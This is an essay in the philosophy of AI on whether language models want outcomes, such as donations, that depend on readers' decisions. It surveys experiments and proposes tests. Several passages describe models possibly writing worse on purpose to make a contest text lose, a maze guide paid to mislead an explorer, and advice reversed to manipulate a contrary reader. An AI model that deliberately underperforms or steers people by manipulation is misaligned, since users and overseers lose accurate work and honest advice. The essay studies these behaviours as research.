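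It would not matter that the want came from someone else. If Pineda-Oliva is right about Radioman, even a demon can give a person a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the same view of the Smallville character, whose designers wrote the goal of holding a party into its description.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to understand a model whose aims seem to change with every request. Perhaps each session produces a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. The fundraiser's session might then contain an agent that wants the charity to have money, but that didn't exist before she typed her request. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal in every session, such as pleasing the user. The money would then be at most a means to that goal, and the same model would write an equally good appeal for a rival charity the next day.

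Both accounts predict the same appeal, so to decide between them we need a case where the fundraiser's wishes conflict with the charity's interests. Suppose she asks for a weak appeal to use as a bad example in a training course, and some of the trainees might donate after reading it. A model that wants only to please her will write a weak appeal, while one that wants the charity to have money has some reason to write a better one than she asked for.

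### Which result the model wants

An appeal has a series of effects, and a model could want any of them. The table lists five possible desires. The first, which Frankish attributes to models, is the desire to play the chat game.

| What the model might want | What would satisfy the want |
|---|---|
| To play the chat game | A reply that is cooperative by human standards |
| To please the fundraiser | Her being happy with the draft |
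| To inform readers | Their knowing what an eye operation costs |
| To persuade readers | Their deciding to give |
| To raise money | The charity's having the money |

Of the five desires, only the desires to persuade and to raise money require anyone to decide to give. The same appeal could serve all five, and we can't tell from the amount raised which desire produced it, since an appeal written only to inform people might raise just as much.

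A single remark by a person also leaves it unclear what the speaker wants. A man who says that the room is cold may want someone to shut the window, or he may just want to talk. We can often tell which from when he stops. Pineda-Oliva defends the *death of desire* principle, that a desire normally ends when the person believes it has been satisfied. If the man keeps hinting until someone shuts the window, he probably wanted it shut. Similarly, if a chatbot keeps talking to a reader after she has understood the facts, and stops only when it learns that her payment has gone through, it probably wanted more than to inform her. But a chatbot may also stop for other reasons, for example because its developers trained it not to pester people.

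Ways-specific desires make this kind of inference harder. A model may decline to invent a famine that would double donations and still want the money, just as Millie declines the spoiled milk and still wants milk. It may want only money that people give on the basis of the truth, or it may want money however it is raised but want more strongly to be honest.

The problem would remain even without a reader. A coding agent that deletes a file may want the file gone, more space on the disk, or just to do what the user asked. We can't tell from one deletion which of these it wanted.

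### The nervous tennis player

Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player whose nerves dispose him to serve in the way he believes will produce a double fault, though he very much wants to avoid one. A language model might do something similar. Suppose its instructions mention that its appeals always sound insincere, and the model, which has learned to continue text consistently, then writes one that sounds insincere. A representation of the result would have helped to produce that result without the model wanting it.

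A model might also be disposed to produce donations without wanting them. It could have learned the style of successful appeals from its training text, and could use that style whenever someone asks for an appeal, whatever the effect on readers.

An action-based theorist can answer Stampe by stressing that Stalnaker's "ways" is plural. The player presumably knows he could fault more reliably by hitting the ball straight into the net, but he has no tendency to do that. He is disposed only to make one nervous movement, whereas someone who wanted to lose the point would use any available method. By the same test, the insincere appeal would be little evidence of a desire unless the model also took other opportunities to put readers off.

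The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead take a desire to be a state that has the *function* of producing a certain result, whether or not it disposes anyone to produce it. The player's belief that he is about to double-fault does not have the function of causing double faults, so it is not a desire to double-fault.

A model's states would presumably get their functions from training. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, because training tends to keep settings that reduce a model's errors, as natural selection tends to keep traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. They use the comparison to discuss what a model's internal states represent, but it can be extended to desire. Later in training, people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies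 like the ones rated highly. Donations normally play no part in this process. On a function-based theory, an ordinary chatbot is therefore more likely to want something close to high ratings than money for the blind.

A charity could train a model differently, by rewarding each appeal according to the money it raised. Each gift would still be someone's free decision, but the gifts would have shaped the model, and raising money would be a plausible function of some of its states. On this theory, a desire can therefore be for an outcome that depends on other people's choices, provided the system has the right history.

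### Judging the constitutive and evidential claims

The constitutive claim is false. The candidate's desire to win consists largely in a disposition to do things that will lead other people to vote for her, and a theory that denied this would not be a theory of desire. The defender can keep premise 2 as a claim about responsibility or the word "cause", but he can't then combine it with premise 1. The examples of the translator and the tennis player don't support the constitutive claim either. They show that someone can reliably produce a result without wanting it, whether the result comes about through muscles or through readers.

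The evidential claim is partly right, and an example with invented probabilities shows which part. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to want the eye charity to have money or to want only to do what users ask. On either hypothesis, it will write a good appeal 95% of the time when a user asks for one. Seeing a good appeal therefore does not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

Now suppose that a user asks for a neutral comparison of two charities, and the model slants it towards the eye charity. If this would happen 40% of the time with a model that wants the charity to have money, and 5% of the time with one that only does what users ask, then the slanted text multiplies the odds in favour of the want by

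0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

The odds were even, so they are now 8 to 1.

We then learn that the user gave the eye charity twenty pounds after reading the comparison. Whether she gives depends on the text and on facts about her, so given the text, her gift is equally likely on both hypotheses and the odds stay at 8 to 1. The defender is right that the money is poor evidence of what the model wants, in the sense that it adds nothing for someone who has already drawn the right conclusions from the text. But we often can't tell by reading which of two appeals will work better. Comparing donations from many readers can then show that the model chose the more effective wording, a fact about the text that we had missed.

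None of this depends on the reader being free to choose. If a coding agent issues a command and the software deletes a file, we also learn nothing from the deletion that we couldn't have learned from the command and the circumstances in which the agent issued it. A reader's decision matters mainly to someone who sees the outcome but not the text. That person can infer the command from a missing file with some confidence, but can infer very little from a gift of twenty pounds about what the donor had read.

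## Testing whether a model's text is aimed past the reader's decision

A single appeal for the eye charity fits many aims, from pleasing the fundraiser to raising money for the charity. To find out which aim shapes the text, we have to change the circumstances and see whether the text changes too. Someone who wants an outcome acts differently when the outcome at stake or the way to reach it changes, while someone who only wants to write well or do as the user asks responds to what would improve the writing or what the user requests.

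### Changing the stakes, the reader and the user

Suppose a model enters an appeal in a contest, and readers vote on the entries. If its appeal wins, a sponsor will give £10,000 to the eye charity. In a second version, the money would go to a cause the model seems to give little weight to. The topic, the readers and the instructions stay the same. A model whose goal is to get money to the eye charity has more reason to write well in the first version, but a model whose only goal is to write a good appeal has the same reason in both.

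We can also keep the outcome fixed and change the reader. Suppose a man asks whether to give twenty pounds to an eye charity or to another charity. The model rates the eye charity higher, but it has a record of his past behaviour showing that he always does the opposite of what anyone advises. A model that aims to give good advice will still recommend the eye charity, while one that aims to get the eye charity the money will recommend the other.

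Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives to the eye charity if the model recommends it, and *q* the probability that he gives to it if the model recommends the other charity. A model that aims to get money to the eye charity should recommend it only when *p* is greater than *q*, whereas a model that aims only to give the right advice should ignore both probabilities. For most readers *p* is greater, so both aims lead to the same advice, and ordinary conversations don't show which aim the model has. For the contrary reader, *p* might be 0.1 and *q* 0.9, so the two aims lead to opposite advice.

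The test works the same way whether or not the reader is free. We could replace the man with a faulty payment program that always pays the charity the message doesn't name. Then *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, and a model that aims to get the money to one charity should again name the other. If a model reversed its advice for the program but not for the man, it might aim at the money only if he gives it freely, as John wants Janet's love only if she gives it freely.

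The economic model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to advice that can vary by degree. An advisor wants a client to reach a certain decision. If the advisor expects the client to follow its recommendation, it recommends that decision. If it expects her to consult a personal AI that recommends something else, it shifts its recommendation in the opposite direction. For example, an advisor that wants a donor to give £20, and expects her to split the difference between its figure and an AI's suggestion of £10, should recommend £30. The shift is pointless if the client hardly ever consults the AI or always does what it recommends. The model describes an ideal advisor, not how language models behave, but an experimenter can use it to predict which way the text should shift and when it should stop shifting.

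A model that gives the contrary reader the same advice as everyone else may still be aiming to get the money to the eye charity. It may be unwilling to recommend a charity it thinks is worse, as Millie was unwilling to drink spoiled milk. The experimenter can allow for this by letting the model choose which of two true facts to mention. A model that has this aim but won't mislead anyone could tell most readers how cheap an eye operation is, and tell the contrary reader how much the charity spends on its offices. The experimenter could also wrongly conclude that a model has this aim, because a model may reverse its advice after taking the remark about the man's contrariness as a hint about what the user wants it to do. The instructions therefore have to make clear what the user wants.

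The third change sets the user's wishes against the outcome. Suppose a fundraiser for a rival charity asks for help with an appeal to the eye charity's donors, who can afford to give to only one charity. A model aiming to please her will write a good appeal, while a model aiming to get the money to the eye charity has a reason to write a poor one.

The table shows what to expect if one aim dominates. The last row is for a model with no relevant aim, whose text follows patterns in its training.

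| What shapes the text | A preferred outcome if the text succeeds | A reader who does the opposite | A user who wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | No change, unless the user cares about the outcome | The advice that the user asked for | Text that serves the user |
| Giving sound advice | No change | The same advice | Sound advice, even if unwelcome |
| Bringing about the outcome | Better text | The opposite advice | Text that serves the outcome |
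| Learned associations | A change that depends on the words in the prompt | A change that depends on the words in the prompt | A change that depends on the words in the prompt |

*The Point of No Return* (2026) combines the second and third changes in a game. A model guides an explorer who sees only the nearby squares of a maze and tries to get out in as few moves as possible. The guide has the shortest route, but under its instructions it earns more the longer the explorer stays. On each turn the guide recommends a direction, and the explorer either passes or challenges the recommendation. Challenging bad advice moves the explorer two steps along the best route, but challenging good advice loses it a turn.

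A guide whose goal is delay should therefore mislead an explorer who is about to pass but tell the truth to one who is about to challenge, as with the contrary reader. The game is less useful here because its instructions state the guide's goal. A guide that played perfectly would show that a model can pursue a goal through someone else's decisions, but not which goals it pursues when nobody has assigned it one.

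### A writing contest with promised outcomes

The most direct attempt at the stakes test is Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a certain religion or nationality, and others were political policies. From these choices, they inferred how each model ranked the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices set aside for checking, so the models were choosing consistently.

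The models then competed in four kinds of writing: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if judges picked the model's text as the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts on the same task, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models compared the texts without seeing the promises, and the majority decided which was better.

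The promised outcome therefore depended on the judges' choices. The model could influence the judges only by writing well, because its instructions were not to mention the contest or the sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman excluded ties from the results in the table, so a change that made no difference should produce wins about half the time.

| Change to the prompt | Wins for the changed version | 95% interval |
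|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| A preferred outcome instead of the baseline | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
| An exhortation to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any of the four tasks. The exhortation improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also lengthened the incident reports by about 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

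The 48.6% should be interpreted cautiously because the baseline prompt was not neutral. It included a promise to fund a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, which a model might value as much as anything in its own ranking. But the researchers also used a contest with no promised outcome. Compared with that contest, the texts did not improve as the promised outcome rose in the model's ranking, and even a promise to save 1,000 lives did not improve them.

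A small effect is still possible. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and low-ranked outcomes were ties. If the true figure were 53.6%, the top of its interval, the preferred outcome would win only about three more comparisons than it lost in every hundred, ties included. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small in any one model, but an effect as large as the exhortation's would have been obvious.

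These results fit the first row of the table of predictions best. The models responded to exhortations, which state what the user wants, but mostly didn't respond to the promised outcomes, which state what would happen if the judges liked the text. A defender of premise 2 can't cite this result as support, though, because his argument would have held equally well under the opposite result.

### Disbelief, ceilings and reactions to harm

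The models may not have believed that any sponsor would save a panda because of an essay. This objection matters because Stalnaker's definition includes a clause about beliefs. A person who thinks a lottery is fake may not buy a ticket, however much she wants the prize. If the models thought the promise was fictional, the contest is weak evidence of what they want.

Zhou and Ackerman can reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of contest and did change the text. Ackerman adds that when the models reasoned before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion about the scenario and much more often seemed to take it at face value. The change in the text shows that the models didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor, but not that they believed it, because a model could react to a harmful phrase without believing that anyone would carry out the plan. Their written reasoning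 is more relevant evidence, although it may not reveal everything that affects their answers.

The models were capable of writing better essays, since the exhortation improved on the same baseline that preferred outcomes failed to beat. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the main result. The researchers also tried tasks with objectively correct answers. On one set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one, and 57.3% with no incentive.

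This answers the objection about ability, but training may also impose a ceiling. Developers train models to do good work whatever the user's cause, and a model might have learned to keep to that standard unless the user asks for more. Its own preferences would then barely show in its text, just as a civil servant with strong views about some policies may still draft every letter with the same care.

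The effect of harmful outcomes is the hardest part of the experiment to interpret. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and they excluded replies in which a model refused to write. The remaining texts lost to those written for the contest with no promised outcome, most clearly among grant abstracts, where they won only 29.9% of the time. They were also shorter than those texts, by about 15 words for essays and 20 for abstracts.

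The models seem to have been trying to lose so that the sponsor would not fund the harm. If so, their text was aimed past the judges' decision after all, at preventing an outcome. But training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it tend to write less, and less well, whenever the prompt mentions something harmful, much as nerves make Stampe's tennis player double-fault.

Researchers could help decide between these explanations by reversing the promise in the prompt, so that the sponsor will fund the harmful project only if the model's text *loses*. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, whereas one merely reacting to the harmful words should still write worse. The published contests can't separate the two explanations because their outcomes always depended on winning. The same reversal would improve the test of preferred outcomes, because a model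 trying to save the pandas would have a reason to write badly if losing saved them.

### Stated motivation and donation advice

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between what models report and what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, they asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave fairly consistent ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, and the models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other.

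This result seems to conflict with that of the writing contest, but the contest kept the task the same and changed the outcome. Nahum and colleagues changed the task, so a high rating may partly reflect how well the model could do it. Their analysis supports this, because motivation ratings were higher for tasks that a model also rated high on mastery and low on fear. That could explain why models did somewhat better on the tasks they rated highly. The researchers also stopped the models once they had chosen, so the choice did not commit them to any work.

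In another part of the study, Nahum and colleagues varied the consequences of success, for example by telling models that completing a task would earn them $1,000. The offer made models report more motivation and choose the task more often, but its effects on the quality of their work were mixed. Models did reliably worse when told that the task was pointless. Threatening to take money away increased effort and performance more than offering money did in all but one model. Overall, incentives affected what the models chose more reliably than how well they worked, which is roughly what Zhou and Ackerman also found.

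An experiment by AISI comes closer to the charity appeal. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then had a simulated user ask which of two recipients to support. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but the ranking of their recommendations correlated with their stated preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the models tended to suggest more for the recipients they preferred. They were also more likely to refuse to give advice about recipients they liked less.

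A real user who followed this advice would move money towards the recipients that the model ranked highly. But the match doesn't show whether the advice was aimed at getting them the money. A model that judges the eye charity to be better will name it both when asked which charity it prefers and when asked where to give. The researchers think their results probably reflect associations learned in training, not the pursuit of a goal. They also note that their prompt acknowledged the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The contrary reader would be a natural addition to this design. If the models still recommended their favourites to a user who was sure to do the opposite, they were probably giving their honest opinion and not trying to direct his money.

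Slama and colleagues also tested whether models answered more accurately when a recipient they preferred would benefit. The user was in a competition, and each correct answer to a question about a short passage would let him donate prize money to a named recipient. Two of the five models answered slightly more questions correctly for recipients they preferred, one tended the other way, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, they detected no effect in any model, although this part of the study was too small to find a slight one.

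The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences when they are doing a task for a user. This would be another instance of the ceiling from training. If they are right, preferences should show most where several answers are equally helpful, as in advice about where to donate. The same results would also appear if the models had opinions about charities but no wish to act on them, because they would give an opinion when a user asked for one and a correct answer when a user asked for that.

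### Stability across prompts

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as using many means to reach one goal. They call for more research on how stable a model's behaviour is when the prompt changes, and suggest testing this with its strategies in games. A model whose plans held up when someone rephrased the instructions would be a better candidate for having desires.

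They require the goal to stay the same even when the text changes. Someone who wants the eye charity to have money will say different things to a sceptic, a regular donor and the contrary reader, but those differences should all push the money in the same direction. Changes that have nothing to do with the money, such as the order of the options or the spelling of a word, should make little difference.

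It isn't always obvious which changes are irrelevant. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium option and an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure rather than practical needs. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, but that hardly counts as instability, since someone buying a treat may well want the better product. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account is a less obvious reason to choose the premium option, and it had the smallest effect, an increase of 36%. People's choices shift in similar ways, so requiring perfect stability would exclude human desires too.

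Some dispositions do survive opposing instructions. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes models trained to have contrasting personalities. One version of a small model answered recommendations by asking for more information 74.8% of the time, while the version with the contrasting personality did so 5.9% of the time. Prompts telling the models to act against their trained personality sometimes reversed their choices, but didn't consistently cancel the influence of the training. But a habit of asking questions may serve no further goal, and the same could be true of any stable tendency to recommend one charity.

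Consistency within one kind of question doesn't guarantee consistency outside it. The models in the writing contest ranked outcomes very consistently in forced choices, but the rankings did not predict how well they wrote. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences with choices in the last round of economic games, where players no longer have to think about anyone's next move. The researchers inferred each model's preferences from its answers to separate questions and used them to predict the results of that round. The predictions differed from the actual results most consistently in the amount of money the model itself received. For the other player's money and for environmental outcomes, the effect of the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

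Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a model with stable attitudes might sometimes say different things in different sessions because it doesn't always say what it believes. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis that the model has stable attitudes harder to test, since almost any pattern of answers could then fit a stable set of beliefs. We would need independent evidence of the hidden belief, perhaps from the model's internal states.

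Combining the contrary reader with many prompts would be a better test than using either alone. Suppose a researcher writes the request for advice in 100 ways and tries each with an ordinary reader and with the contrary one. An unstable model will often change its recommendation between the two readers for no good reason. But if the reader doesn't affect its recommendations, changes that would get the eye charity more money should be about as common as changes that would get it less. If the model makes the first kind of change with 40 prompts and the second kind with only 8, its instability can't easily explain the difference. The model would be responding to how the reader is going to decide, in a way that gets money to the eye charity. The researcher would still have to check that it wasn't just following the user's apparent wishes.
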